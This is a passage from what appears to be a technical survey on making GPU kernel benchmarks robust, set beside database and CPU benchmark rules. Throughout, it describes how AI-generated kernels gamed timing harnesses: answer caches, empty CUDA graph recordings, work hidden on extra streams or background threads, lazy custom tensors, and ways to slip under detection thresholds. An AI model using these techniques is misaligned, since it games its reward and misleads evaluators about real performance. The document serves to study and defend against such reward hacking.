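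The project merged this change in April 2026, but only for that task's harness. In July the eigendecomposition harness was still repeating its inputs. Ammaar-Alam preferred using new inputs to synchronizing after every call because new inputs add nothing to the timed region. On the matrix multiplication task above, another contributor found that synchronizing after each call raised the measured time from about 23 to 266 microseconds.

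New inputs should be independent random draws. If a harness doubled every number in an old matrix, the eigenvectors would stay the same and the eigenvalues would double, so a candidate could adapt a stored answer with almost no computation. Reordering the matrices in a batch has a similar weakness.

Some harnesses use new inputs only to check correctness. *CANN Bench* has an optional second trial that draws another batch, adds a small perturbation to every floating-point tensor and runs the candidate again. This catches a candidate that caches its first output by memory address. A candidate that caches by input content would find no match, compute the second answer and pass. It could still use its cache during the timing phase if that phase repeats an input. The benchmark's default leaderboard run does not include the second trial.

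### Recordings that replay no work

Some candidates return an old answer without using any key. A CUDA graph is a recording of GPU operations that a program can replay together, which avoids the overhead of launching each kernel separately. PyTorch records the graph on a separate stream. Lin and colleagues found a candidate whose kernel, written with a different library, did not receive that stream. The kernel ran once during recording and filled the output buffer with the right result, but the recording was empty. During timing, each replay finished almost immediately and left the old result in the buffer.

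The harness can catch an empty recording by changing the input before a replay and checking the output afterward, because the buffer will still hold the answer to the old input. Filling the buffer with NaN before each replay also exposes the fault. Shifting addresses does not, since an empty recording performs no lookups. When the input changes, a correct candidate has to copy it into the memory that its recording reads, and this copy should be included in the timed region.

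The harness can create a similar problem when it does the recording itself. AMD times some kernels by recording enough repetitions to fill about 1 millisecond, then dividing the total time by the number of repetitions. A kernel that takes 10 microseconds is repeated about 100 times on the same input. If the candidate looks up a stored answer while the harness is recording, the recording and its replays contain no computation. To give each repetition its own input, the harness would have to record calls on 100 separate buffers. This is often practical, because a kernel that finishes in 10 microseconds cannot read much data.

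### What fresh inputs cost

Preparing large inputs in advance can take a lot of memory. At 4 bytes per single-precision number, the batch of 640 matrices of size 512 × 512 takes about 671 megabytes. A harness that prepares 100 such inputs needs about 67 gigabytes, or about 134 gigabytes if it also keeps 100 sets of eigenvectors for later checking. Both would fit in the 192 gigabytes on NVIDIA's B200, but they would leave little memory for the candidate, and a smaller GPU could not hold them.

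A harness can use fewer resources by generating each input just before its call, outside the timed region, and checking each output before the next call. The B200 can move up to 8 terabytes per second, so writing 671 megabytes takes at least 0.084 milliseconds. Even if generating the numbers takes ten times as long, 100 inputs add less than a tenth of a second. Twinkle's honest solver needed about 107 milliseconds per call for ordinary dense matrices of this size, or nearly 11 seconds for 100 calls. Inputs with prescribed eigenvalues take longer to generate because the harness must build them by matrix multiplication. For a kernel that only reads and writes the tensor once, generation could take longer than the kernel itself, which would lengthen the evaluation but not the measured time.

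Checking usually takes more computation. The eigendecomposition checker can test an answer by multiplying matrices, without solving the problem, but most kernel benchmarks need the reference's output for every new input. KernelBench would have to compute 100 reference answers instead of five. It already runs the reference PyTorch program 100 times to time the baseline, so a harness could save those outputs for the comparison, as long as the candidate cannot access them.

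The harness must also keep the candidate from reading inputs prepared in advance, or the candidate could solve them early. *PyGPUBench*, a library for timing kernels that may cheat, moves these inputs to GPU memory that PyTorch doesn't track. It copies each input back just before launching the kernel.

Starting a new process for every timed call would remove stored answers along with everything else in the candidate's memory, but it would take far longer. *KREX* (2026), a study of how to share GPUs between benchmarking jobs, measured a typical workload of AI agents optimizing kernels and found that the median job took 2.6 seconds. Start-up and compilation took 81% of that time, and the timed loop took only 0.22 seconds. Repeating the start-up and compilation for each of 100 calls would take about three and a half minutes. Reusing compiled code from disk would reduce this, but the candidate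 might then be able to leave answers on disk too.

Starting a new process is much faster on a CPU. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) asks language models to speed up real Python libraries and runs each timing repetition in a child process. The child starts as a copy of the parent's memory, and whatever it stores disappears when it ends. This stops answers from passing between repetitions, but not between calls within one repetition. In the benchmark's pandas example, each repetition calls the workload five times. If the first call stored its answer and the other four reused it in almost no time, the total time would fall to about a fifth. GPU harnesses can't use this method unchanged, because CUDA does not work in a child process copied from a parent that has already started using the GPU.

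### How to tell whether a candidate is remembering

Twinkle suggests flagging candidates whose first call is much slower than later ones. This check alone produces false alarms, because an honest candidate also compiles code and allocates workspaces on its first call. A more specific test is to warm up the candidate, then compare its time on a repeated input with its time on a new input of the same shape, clearing the L2 cache before each measurement. An honest candidate takes about the same time on both unless its speed depends on the input values. A candidate with an answer cache is much slower on the new input.

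A harness that compares a fresh process with a reused one should first warm up the fresh process on a different input, then time both on the test input. If the reused process is still much faster, it has probably kept something specific to that input. The comparison will miss answers that the candidate saved in a file, since the fresh process can read them too.

The harness can also detect an answer cache from retained GPU memory. The total isn't very informative because workspaces use memory too, but the harness can run ten different inputs of the same shape and check whether retained memory grows with each. A workspace stops growing after the first call, whereas an answer cache adds an entry each time until it reaches its limit.

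Another of Twinkle's tests runs more distinct inputs than the cache can hold. The 900 MiB cache had room for only one 640 MiB answer, so alternating between two inputs with answers that size would have exposed it. A candidate with no memory limit could store more than 200 such answers on a B200, and others in CPU memory. A harness that cycles through a fixed set of inputs may therefore need a very large set. If a cache holds 50 answers and the harness cycles through 100 inputs, a candidate that keeps the first 50 answers can still skip half of the work. Never repeating an input removes the need to guess how many answers a candidate can store.

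To catch a key that samples only part of the input, the harness can change some numbers between calls. A change at one random position among the 168 million numbers has about a 1 in 655,000 chance of hitting one of Twinkle's 256 samples, so the candidate would almost certainly return its old answer. That answer fails if the change shifts the correct answer by more than the tolerance. However, a GPU that reads 8 terabytes per second could in principle read the whole input in under 0.1 milliseconds, so a candidate could use a key that covers every number, which this test would not catch.

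When the auditors in *Omokage* suspect caching, they make two calls with different inputs. Comparing the outputs would expose an address cache, but a content cache gives correct outputs for both calls, so the auditors also have to compare times. They time the setup phase separately to find work the candidate has moved there.

### When reuse is legitimate

Outside a benchmark, memoization is often the right thing to do. Twinkle gives the example of a service whose clients keep asking for the eigendecomposition of the same matrix. Such a service should return the stored answer, and 1.203 milliseconds would be a real measurement of its response time. *SWE-fficiency* credited a model with a small optimization of this kind in the plotting library matplotlib. The model's patch stored the last rotation matrix and reused it when the next rotation had the same angle, which made the test workload 2.4x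 faster, compared with 1.9x for the human expert's patch.

The argument against counting such a gain in a kernel benchmark is that the harness determines how often inputs repeat. Let T be the time to compute an answer, c the time to check the cache and h the share of calls whose input has come before. The average time with a cache is then c + (1 − h)T. With T = 29.932 and c = 1.203 milliseconds, the cache saves time when more than about 4% of inputs are repeats. If half are repeats, the average is 16.2 milliseconds. If none are, it is 31.1 milliseconds, slightly slower than having no cache. The leaderboard reported 1.203 milliseconds because its harness had run the candidate on every input before timing it, and nobody had claimed that inputs would repeat this way in real use. The score also left out the GPU memory, up to 900 MiB, that the cache held between calls.

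The entry was also unfair to the other entrants. Twinkle understood the competition to be for solvers that compute each answer when called, and considered it meaningless to compare their computations with its own lookup. It therefore treated the score as an exploit.

Where a benchmark allows reuse, Twinkle proposes publishing two times: a cold-input time for matrices the candidate has not received before, and a warm-cache time for a matrix it has already solved. Other tools already measure more than one condition. bernhardmgruber (2025) changed NVIDIA's benchmarking tool NVBench to show both cold and batch measurements, because the two can differ substantially, and FlashInfer's timing function has a warm-L2 mode. In both tools, though, the differences come from how the hardware runs the kernel, which is still meant to compute its result on every run.

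A user who knows how often inputs repeat could use the cold-input and warm-cache times in the formula above to estimate how long a solver would take. The two times would be less useful for ranking, because any entrant could put the same dictionary in front of any solver, and differences in warm-cache time would then mostly depend on how fast each candidate makes its keys. A leaderboard for eigensolvers should rank by cold-input time and report warm-cache time, if at all, as extra information.

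The choice is harder when only part of the input repeats. During inference, a neural network applies the same weights to new data on every call, and a kernel may run faster if it rearranges the weights once and keeps the result. Real programs benefit from this, but a harness that generates new weights for each call would not measure the speedup. The task's specification therefore has to state which inputs stay fixed and whether the time spent preparing them counts, as MLPerf and database benchmarks do with their rules on caching. The harness can then change all the other inputs on every call.

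## Benchmark rules for databases, processors and machine-learning inference

Database and computer vendors competed on published benchmarks long before AI systems wrote GPU kernels. A vendor usually runs the test on its own machine, so the organization behind the benchmark can't rely on code alone to catch false results. It also sets rules for what counts as a fair result and requires vendors to disclose how they got theirs. Some organizations also require an audit.

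### How stored answers broke TPC-D

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body that publishes database benchmarks, approved TPC-D in April 1995. TPC-D measured how fast a database answers complex queries about large tables. The queries were meant to represent ad hoc ones, which a database cannot prepare for, but every vendor knew them in advance.

Vendors used this knowledge to build materialized views, which are stored query results that the database updates when the underlying data changes. If a table lists six million sales in 25 countries and a query asks for the total in each country, the database can read 25 stored totals instead of adding up six million prices. *The Making of TPC-DS* explains that databases used these views automatically, by rewriting the query to read the stored totals.

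IBM shipped materialized views in its DB2 database around the end of 1998, and ESJ's *Materialized Views Bring Queries to New Heights* (1999) reports that they broke TPC records. Oracle also had the feature, and *All's Fair?* (Otey, 1999) recounts that the company offered $1 million to anyone who could show that Microsoft's SQL Server was not 100 times slower than Oracle 8i on one TPC-D query.

Microsoft replied by blaming the benchmark. According to a post archived by Oracle FAQ (2000), it complained that vendors built their summary tables during the data load, which TPC-D did not time. Microsoft had an interest in saying so, because SQL Server did not yet support materialized views. But the TPC also concluded that TPC-D was "effectively broken", as *The Making of TPC-DS* puts it, and made it obsolete on 6 April 1999.

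Two benchmarks, TPC-H and TPC-R, replaced TPC-D. TPC-H kept the ad hoc questions and restricted precomputation. TPC-R allowed precomputation because it covered regular reports, whose questions a company knows in advance. Twinkle's proposal to publish separate cold-input and warm-cache times for an eigensolver is based on the same reasoning.

### Random questions on changing data

Revision 3.0.1 of the TPC-H specification (TPC, 2022) sets out the current rules for the benchmark, which has eight tables and 22 queries about a wholesale supplier. Vendors may still create indexes and materialized views, but each can draw on only one table and cover only a primary key, a foreign key (a column that links to another table) or a date. A view of sales per country would break both limits because it needs several tables and stores price totals.

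Each query also has at least one blank that TPC's query generator fills at random. The first query, for example, totals all items shipped up to a randomly chosen date between 60 and 120 days before 1 December 1998. The random seed is the time the database finished loading, to the second. A vendor therefore cannot know the exact queries while loading the data, and TPC prohibits delaying the end of the load in a way that would make the seed predictable.

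Between the end of the load and the start of the test, the vendor knows the seed and could use that time to prepare answers. TPC's rules let the vendor do things like take backups or restart the machine during that interval, but forbid anything likely to improve the result. The load phase also may not include the benchmark's queries or similar ones, so a vendor cannot warm up the database on them as KernelBench does with kernels.

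Randomly chosen queries can repeat. The first query has only 61 possible cut-off dates, and the largest permitted database requires at least 11 query streams, which are simulated users who each run all 22 queries. If each of 11 streams draws its date independently, the chance that at least two draw the same one is about 62%. A database that stores query results could then return the stored result for the repeated query, as long as the data had not changed in between.

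TPC-H changes the data with two refresh functions. One adds new orders equal to 0.1% of the original number, each with one to seven items, and the other deletes the same number of old orders. Any index or view must reflect a change by the time the database commits it. These updates happen inside the timed run, so the time spent keeping the vendor's stored structures current counts toward the result. However, when several streams run at once, the vendor may schedule the refreshes separately from the queries, so a refresh need not fall between two matching queries.

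The performance test has two parts:

1. In the power run, the database adds the new orders, answers the 22 queries one after another for a single user, and then deletes the old orders.
2. In the throughput run, several streams send their queries at the same time, each in a different order, while another stream carries out refreshes.

Let SF be the scale factor, which is roughly the size of the database in gigabytes, G the geometric mean of the 24 times in the power run, S the number of query streams and T the length of the throughput run. With times in seconds, the results are:

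Power = 3600 × SF / G

Throughput = 22 × S × 3600 × SF / T

QphH = √(Power × Throughput)

Because the power figure uses a geometric mean, a single stored answer can raise it substantially. Suppose each of the 24 steps in the power run takes 100 seconds, and a stored result then cuts one query to 0.01 seconds. The total time falls by only 4%, but the power figure rises by 47%. TPC limits this gain by setting a minimum query time of one thousandth of the longest query time. In this example, the 0.01 seconds would count as 0.1 seconds, and the power figure would rise by 33%.

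TPC also makes it hard to move work outside the timed region. Each query is timed until the driver, the program that submits the queries, sends the next one. If the database returns an answer before finishing all the work, the remaining work overlaps with later queries and can slow them down.

Finally, the vendor performs the power and throughput runs twice and must report the lower QphH of the two. The second time, it may use the same seeds, which would help a database that caches answers. But a faster second run doesn't improve the score, because the vendor must then report the first run's result. A GPU harness that averages many calls on one input does reward caching, because reusing a stored answer lowers the average time.

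### Features built for the benchmark

A benchmark special is a feature built to raise a benchmark result and of little use outside it. TPC prohibits such features and uses seven questions to identify them:

1. Can users get the feature, with documentation and support?
2. Do restrictions make it useless for much beyond TPC benchmarks?
3. Is it poorly integrated into the larger product?
4. Does it exploit the limits of the benchmark, such as its small set of queries, in a way that would not help in general?
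5. Does the vendor discourage customers from using it, or fail to promote it?
6. Does it require unusual skill?
7. Do customers in that market use it, or is there evidence that they will?

TPC weighs the answers together and bans a feature if the clear preponderance of the evidence indicates that it is a benchmark special.

Twinkle's cached eigensolver would do badly on the fourth question, because it was fast only on repeated inputs. Materialized views would pass most of the seven questions because they were documented features that customers could use for real work, so TPC-H needs a separate rule to restrict them.

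TPC makes a similar distinction for settings. A vendor may choose only settings that a database administrator could reasonably pick using the public documentation and a general knowledge of the workload. The vendor may also record how the database program runs on a sample workload and reorganize the program accordingly, but the sample must use queries 1, 2, 4 and 5 with their default values. The other 18 queries aren't used for tuning, so a gain on them at least comes from something they share with those four.

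### The auditor and the full disclosure report

TPC-H checks most of its answers outside the timed run. The vendor runs the queries with default values on a separate qualification database, for which TPC publishes the correct answers. Counts must match exactly, while sums may be off by up to $100 and averages by 1%.

As in KernelBench, the checked run is therefore separate from the timed one. To address this, TPC requires every part of the system to be the same in the qualification test and the performance test. The rule's effectiveness depends on how well the system is inspected, because a database could recognize the default values without any visible change to its settings.

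An independent auditor certified by the TPC carries out that inspection. The auditor validates the refresh functions and can require extra tests if the standard ones leave doubts. If a vendor has to fix an error in the TPC's query generator, the auditor reviews the fix, but other parties can still challenge the result over the fix's consequences.

The vendor must also publish a full disclosure report with every result. It covers the start-up settings of every database session, the scripts used for profile tuning and any changes to the wording of the queries. In 2010 the TPC added a requirement to archive query output. A competitor who doubts a result can therefore check the vendor's own files for what caused it. The vendor has to state the price of the whole system too, so a result that depends on expensive hardware looks worse on the second official measure, price per unit of performance.

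The TPC warns in its TPC-H specification that "no finite series of tests can prove" that a database fully supports the reliability properties the benchmark requires. Unlike a fixed program, an auditor can add tests when something looks suspicious, but the auditor still examines only what the vendor shows and what the extra tests cover.

### Cold runs, hot runs and result caches

*ClickBench* is a less formal benchmark for analytical databases. ClickHouse maintains it and makes one of the competing databases. The benchmark relies on public scripts instead of certified auditors. Each script installs a database, loads a table of 99,997,497 records based on real web traffic and runs 43 fixed queries three times each.

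The first run of a query is the cold run. The second and third are hot runs, and the faster of them counts. All three use the same query on the same data, so a database that stores query results could replace both hot runs with lookups. ClickHouse deals with this by distinguishing between what a cache holds:

- Contributors should disable caches of query results.
- The database may cache source data.
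- It may generally cache intermediate data, but not near the end of a query, where the effect would be similar to storing the result.

Suppose a query counts visits per country and then sorts the countries. If the database caches the counts, it only has to do the sorting. The cached counts are technically intermediate data, but caching them saves nearly all the work.

Readers cannot tell from query times alone which kind of cache a database used, so they have to check the settings. In results for ClickHouse's cloud service dated 28 January 2026, one query took 71 milliseconds on the first run and 4 milliseconds on each of the next two. Either source data kept in memory or a stored result could produce such a drop.

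In *QuestDB Benchmark Compliance Issue* (xe-nvdk), a user alleges that the entry for the database QuestDB ran with result caching on. The user says that caching was on by default and that the two benchmark scripts did not turn it off. Anyone can check whether the complaint is right by reading the scripts, which are public. The complaint also shows how a default setting can make a database break a caching rule without anyone writing code to exploit the benchmark.

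Cold runs had a similar problem because ClickBench used to clear only the operating system's disk cache beforehand, which favoured databases that keep a lot of data in their own memory. By early 2026 ClickHouse required contributors to restart the database as well, or to label the entry as lukewarm. Restarting clears the database's memory but not answers saved to disk. QuestDB points out that contributors can only restart the server and clear the cache when the database runs on the benchmark machine, which excludes managed cloud services.

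ClickBench also counts overhead that TPC-D ignored. Its combined score weights hot runs at 60%, cold runs at 20%, load time at 10% and storage size at 10%. These weights alone would not deter precomputation. The score is a weighted geometric mean, so doubling the load time worsens it by about 7%, while making long hot queries ten times faster improves it almost fourfold. ClickHouse therefore needs its separate rule that entries with precomputed summary tables are out of competition.

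### Large differences without any trick

Even when nobody stores an answer, whoever runs a benchmark can change the outcome a great deal. Raasveldt, Holanda and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fair Benchmarking Considered Difficult* (2018) by running TPC-H queries on a desktop computer, using one processor thread and a database of about 1 gigabyte. They reported median times.

| Change | Query | Time before | Time after |
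| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MariaDB stores amounts as floating-point numbers instead of exact decimals | 1 | 12.18 s | 4.70 s |
| MonetDB runs as an optimized build instead of one with debugging checks | 1 | 1.58 s | 0.87 s |
| PostgreSQL runs with different configuration settings | 9 | 0.47 s | 0.27 s |
| A hand-written program replaces MonetDB | 1 | 0.87 s | 0.03 s |

The first change determines whether MariaDB is the slowest or the fastest system in the comparison. On the same query, PostgreSQL took 9.73 seconds and SQLite took 8.19. MariaDB was slower than both with decimals and faster than both with floating-point numbers. TPC-H allows either format, so readers can't explain the difference in ranking unless the report lists the column types.

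The second and third changes affect the baseline. Researchers have little reason to tune an existing system that they are comparing with their own. A forgotten compiler option in the MonetDB test would have given a competitor a false speedup of 1.8x. Disclosure helps here too, but only if readers know the other system well enough to notice poor settings.

The hand-written program was 29 times faster than MonetDB, but it only had to answer one query, while a full database must handle arbitrary queries, updates and several users. In their slides, Raasveldt and colleagues describe a paper from a leading conference that compared a prototype with the database HyPer on TPC-H's first query. The prototype's code contained the number of groups in the answer and a matching hash function, so it relied on facts about the test data. They recommend changing the data and checking the output again, which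 would expose such a program if the change affects those facts.

Raasveldt and colleagues also warn against leaving preparation out of the measured time. MonetDB can automatically build an index the first time it runs a query that selects a range of values. If a researcher discards that first run as a warm-up, later queries use the index, but the results omit the time spent building it. They recommend reporting cold and hot runs separately and giving every system the same preparation.

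Such lapses seem to be common. Raasveldt and colleagues cite a survey that found benchmarking errors in 96% of 50 papers from leading computer systems venues. They also note that scientific papers very rarely follow the full TPC-H specification. Most academic "TPC-H results" therefore use the benchmark's queries without its auditor, disclosure report or restrictions.

### SPEC CPU and the Intel compiler

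The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes benchmarks that test a processor together with its compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. SPEC (2026) released the current version, SPEC CPU 2026, in May. It contains 52 benchmarks, many drawn from real applications, which SPEC supplies as source code for the tester to compile and run. Processor vendors such as Intel also develop compilers, so they can raise a score by improving either the processor or the compiler.

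SPEC allows an optimization only if it produces correct code for a wider class of programs than the benchmarks and the vendor recommends it for such a class. The optimization must also be publicly available, documented and supported. SPEC then applies two main tests to identify "benchmark specials", which are optimizations aimed only at the benchmarks.

Under Test A, an optimization is a special if it recognizes a benchmark by a name or path, if the compiler contains part of the benchmark's code or data, or if the optimization depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark before compilation. Test B, which shows that an optimization is not a special, requires it to make some independently written, real-world code more than 1.75% faster, comparing the median of ten runs with the optimization to the median of ten without it.

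| | Test B met | Test B not met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test A met | SPEC weighs further evidence | Benchmark special |
| Test A not met | Not a benchmark special | SPEC weighs further evidence |

Further evidence includes whether the optimization's conditions are so narrow that other programs would rarely meet them, and whether an open community compiler has adopted it. SPEC also looks at constants built into the optimization. If a constant suits one benchmark, a similar value should be nearly the best choice for at least one real program.

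These tests address cheating that a harness cannot detect from outputs and times. Suppose a compiler recognizes one benchmark and rearranges its data in a way that would suit no other program. The program still computes the right answer during the timed run, and the measured speed is accurate, but it is of little use for predicting the speed of other software.

SPEC reached this conclusion in 2024 about an Intel compiler, which TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* identifies as oneAPI DPC++/C++. According to the notice reproduced in ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, the compiler "specifically improves the performance" of two versions of xalancbmk, an XML-processing benchmark. The notice refers to prior knowledge, which today's Test A also covers.

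SPEC stopped publishing results that used the affected version. It kept existing results public but added the notice to them, so readers could see both the figure and the reason to distrust it. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports more than 2,600 such results, mostly from machines with fourth-generation Xeon processors.

A single optimization can affect so many results because every computer maker that uses the compiler benefits from it, even those that don't know about it. SPEC's overall score is a geometric mean, and this integer suite had ten programs, so doubling the speed of one would raise the score by only about 7%, though that can still decide the ranking between rival processors.

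The case also shows a weakness in SPEC's process. SPEC has no independent auditor, and its rules assume that the tester "is honest". A committee reviews each result before SPEC publishes it on its website. The committee's members include AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA, which all have good reason to examine a competitor's figures, but SPEC still published more than 2,600 results before the ruling. A disclosure report would correctly list the compiler and its options but not show what the compiler did to one program. To apply Test B, somebody must first suspect a particular optimization and find a way to switch it off.

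### Compliance tests in MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs trained machine-learning models. Its rules prohibit systems from detecting the benchmark and behaving differently when they do. Unlike SPEC, MLPerf backs its rules with extra test runs. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) presents the original design, in which a program called the load generator sends samples to the system and times its responses.

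MLPerf bans the caching of queries and results because its load generator draws samples at random from a fixed data set and can draw the same one again. Dell Technologies lists 2,513 samples for the speech-recognition task in version 2.1. In a run of 100,000 requests, each recording would come up about 40 times, and more than 97% of the requests would repeat an earlier one. A system that stored each transcript could answer nearly every request by lookup.

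The original design includes three tests of whether a system follows the rules:

1. An accuracy test during a performance run. The load generator normally does not keep the outputs while it measures speed. In this test it records a random selection of them and compares them with the outputs from the separate accuracy run. A system that does less work when timed will produce differences.
2. A caching test. The load generator measures speed once on samples that are all different and once on repeated samples. A system that is much faster on the repeated samples is probably storing answers.
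3. A test with alternate random seeds. The official seed is public, so a vendor could tune its system to the order in which samples arrive. If performance drops with other seeds, the vendor has probably done this.

Each test can detect a problem that the others miss. A cache returns correct answers, so the accuracy test cannot detect it. Changing the seed doesn't help, because the cache works with samples in any order. The caching test can detect it, but only if the system fills its cache during the run. If a vendor stored the answers to all 2,513 recordings beforehand, unique and repeated samples would run equally fast. The tester would need recordings from outside the data set to detect the stored answers.

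The caching test must also allow for a small difference in speed. A system that processes the same sample many times may run slightly faster because the data is already in a hardware cache, even if it computes every answer. MLPerf must decide how large a difference to accept, and a vendor could escape detection by caching answers for so few requests that the speedup stays within that limit.

The tests do not replace human review. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) lets the auditor examine anything suspicious beyond the listed steps. MLPerf's general submission rules require source code so that others can inspect and reproduce an entry. An inspector reading the code could find a stored table of answers that the caching test missed.

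MLPerf (2019) also states in its first inference rules that its name is a trademark and that results may use it only if they conform to "the letter and spirit" of the rules. The organization can therefore act against an entry that passes every automatic test but defeats the tests' purpose.

### What rules can do that code cannot

The tests and procedures in these benchmarks each detect some failures and miss others:

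| Test or procedure | What it can detect or prevent | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random query values (TPC-H) | Answers prepared before the seed was known | Answers remembered when the same value comes up again |
| Data refreshes (TPC-H) | Free use of stored structures that need updating | Stored structures that are cheap to update |
| Restart before a cold run (ClickBench) | Reliance on data or results in memory | Results saved to disk |
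| Comparison with an optimization on and off (SPEC CPU) | An optimization that helps no other program | An optimization that nobody suspects |
| Accuracy check during a timed run (MLPerf) | Less work or different work during timing | Correct answers from a cache |
| Unique against repeated samples (MLPerf) | Answers stored during the run | Answers stored before the run |
| Alternate seeds (MLPerf) | Tuning to the official order of samples | A cache that works in any order |

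Rules can cover matters that a harness cannot measure, such as whether customers would use a feature or whether an administrator would reasonably choose a setting. TPC and SPEC leave these questions to people who weigh evidence. A rule can also apply after publication, as in the Intel case, and to events long before the test, such as the design of a compiler.

All of this depends on disclosure. *Benchmarks and Obscurantism* (melvyn, 2026) criticizes a comparison that the data company Databricks presented at its keynote, in which ClickHouse appeared to crash on a TPC-H query. According to the post, Databricks did not disclose the hardware or the cache settings. ClickHouse, which published the post and has an interest in the dispute, says its database did not crash on the same query and handled about 420 queries per second on a single machine. Without the cache settings, outsiders cannot tell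 whether either figure in such a comparison comes from computed or stored answers.

Disclosure also needs sanctions. Competitors can challenge TPC results, SPEC can attach a notice or demand a new test, and MLPerf can withhold the use of its name. These measures work on companies that care about their reputation and expect to submit again. A search program has no reputation, so a sanction must either apply to the people who run it or reduce the score that guides the search. To reduce the score, the harness has to detect the violation before it returns the result.

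The number of candidates makes auditing harder still. A database vendor submits a few results a year, and an auditor can spend days on each. Sakana AI's kernel dataset contained more than 17,000 entries. At ten minutes per kernel, a reviewer would need over 2,800 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Leaderboard organizers can audit only the top entries, but a search also uses the scores of thousands of lower-ranked candidates. Some harnesses therefore have language models read the code, and a later section examines the results.

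Several of the older rules are easy to implement in a GPU harness. The harness can choose its random seed after the optimizer has submitted the candidate, as TPC does after the database has loaded. It can run the whole measurement twice and report the slower result. When it combines many tasks in a geometric mean, it can set a minimum time for each so that one almost instant answer does not dominate the score.

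## Making the clock measure the work

The clock for a call starts at t₀ and stops at t₁. The measured time is valid only if all of the candidate's work for that call starts no earlier than t₀ and ends no later than t₁, and the reported time equals t₁ − t₀.

A candidate that stores answers in advance breaks the condition on sᵢ, and new inputs restore it. New inputs don't help when the work ends too late or the clock is wrong, because the candidate may still be computing a correct answer for each one.

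The harness designer also has to decide what counts as work. One Python call can launch several kernels, copy memory or wait for the GPU. *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance*, a guide from the machine-learning compilation project MLC, advises deciding which of these steps belong to the operation before timing anything, and including the same steps for every implementation. If the baseline's time includes copying the result to the CPU and the candidate's doesn't, the harness will report a false speedup even without any cheating.

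### Work on other streams and threads

KernelBench's event timer misses work that a candidate sends outside the main stream. The original harness synchronized the GPU only after recording the end event, so the synchronization could not change that event's timestamp. The harness still waited for the hidden computation before reading the result, and the output was correct.

Li and colleagues ran into this flaw while training CUDA-L1 by reinforcement learning, with measured speed as the reward. In their first version, 82 of the 250 generated implementations (32.8%) used extra streams to appear faster than they were, which produced an overall speedup of 18x. If that figure is a mean and the other 168 implementations averaged 3x, the 82 must have averaged almost 49x. After this and several other fixes, the finished system has a mean speedup of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x.

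Their fix makes the main stream wait for each of the candidate's streams before the harness records the end event. This works only for streams the harness knows about. Synchronizing the whole device covers the rest, provided that it happens in the right place:

1. The harness synchronizes the device, so that no earlier work is still running.
2. It records the start event and calls the candidate.
3. It synchronizes the device again, which makes the CPU wait for every stream.
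4. It records the end event and reads the time between the two.

Step 3 adds some CPU overhead to the measured time, which matters for very short kernels.

Device synchronization can still miss work, because it waits only for work the GPU has already received. Lin and colleagues found agents that handed work to background Python threads. If such a thread launches its kernel just after step 3, the clock stops too early. Their harness therefore monitors the number of active threads. A harness that compares the count just before and just after a call would miss a thread the candidate started during warm-up and kept alive. Legitimate libraries also start threads, so a higher count does not prove cheating.

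A more general defence is to copy the output as soon as the clock stops and check the copy. The result of any late work will be missing from the copy, wherever that work runs. The harness has to fill the output memory with a wrong value beforehand, or an old answer left there could pass the check. Late work can still continue while the copy is being made. For a 100-megabyte output, this takes an H100 about 0.06 milliseconds, because it has to read and write 200 megabytes in total. *PyGPUBench* shortens the time available to late work by starting the checking kernel with as little delay as possible. The kernel checks the entries in random order, so late work cannot reliably stay ahead of it.

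*RealisticTritonBench* gets a similar effect by timing its whole AI framework from another process. The measured interval includes work on any thread, stream or process, and work that finishes too late causes wrong outputs.

Another approach is to time the candidate with and without the extra synchronization and compare the results. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) withholds approval if the synchronized time is at least three times the unsynchronized time and the gap is at least 0.05 milliseconds. These thresholds can miss a lot of hidden work. A candidate that hides half of its running time gives a ratio of about 2, and a kernel that takes 0.04 milliseconds can hide all of its work without reaching the minimum gap. In the team's test, the check missed a program that deliberately hid work on a stream. For that reason, the check can withhold approval but never counts as proof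 of a violation.

### What a ban on streams costs

The harness of Lin and colleagues disallows extra streams. In their tests, 100 submissions (2.5%) used them to hide work. *CANN Bench* restricts multi-stream submissions instead of fully ranking them, because some versions of the software for its processors do not yet show all streams reliably.

Programmers also use streams for legitimate reasons. Suppose a task contains two independent matrix multiplications, each using half of the GPU. In one stream they run one after the other, but using two streams can let them run together in about half the time. A harness that bans extra streams rejects this faster program as invalid.

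Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their ban on extra streams may prevent entrants from fully reproducing the scoring baseline, which PyTorch's compiler helped to produce. They accept this because large language-model kernels usually keep the GPU busy without extra streams. That argument is weaker for benchmarks with many small operations. PyTorch also records CUDA graphs on a separate stream, so a check that rejects every extra stream would reject honest recordings too.

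To allow streams, a designer can require that the candidate, before it returns, make the main stream wait for all the others, so that the end event comes after all the work. To enforce this, the harness needs the output copy described above.

### Outputs that compute only when inspected

A candidate can postpone its work without using another stream. PyTorch lets programmers define new kinds of tensor with their own behaviour. Li and colleagues describe a candidate that stored the inputs in such a tensor and returned it almost immediately. The multiplication took place later, when the harness compared the tensor with the reference's output outside the timed region. The harness therefore received the right answer and recorded almost no time. Users on GitHub discovered this flaw.

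Li and colleagues now run five checks on each output:

- It is a tensor.
- It is an ordinary PyTorch tensor and not a custom type derived from one.
- It is on the expected device.
- It has allocated memory.
- The address of that memory is valid.

Their published code does the second check by comparing the type's name, which another type can easily reuse. The check by Lin and colleagues is stronger because it requires the type itself to be PyTorch's own tensor type.

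Even an ordinary tensor with valid memory may not contain the answer yet, because a kernel on another stream may still be writing to it. The harness therefore needs synchronization as well as the type check.

### Work deferred across a batch of calls

To time very short kernels, a harness often measures several calls together and divides the total time by the number of calls. This spreads the overhead of timing events and synchronization over the batch, but the result doesn't show which call did the work. The GPU MODE matrix multiplication exploit took advantage of this. According to a GPU MODE news post (2026), the GPU ran only one kernel.

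In the proposed fix, nataliakokoromyti says the reported time is about a fifteenth of the real time per call. That would be exact if the combined launch took no longer than an ordinary call. If it takes longer, the gain is smaller and comes from avoiding 14 launches and keeping more of the GPU busy.

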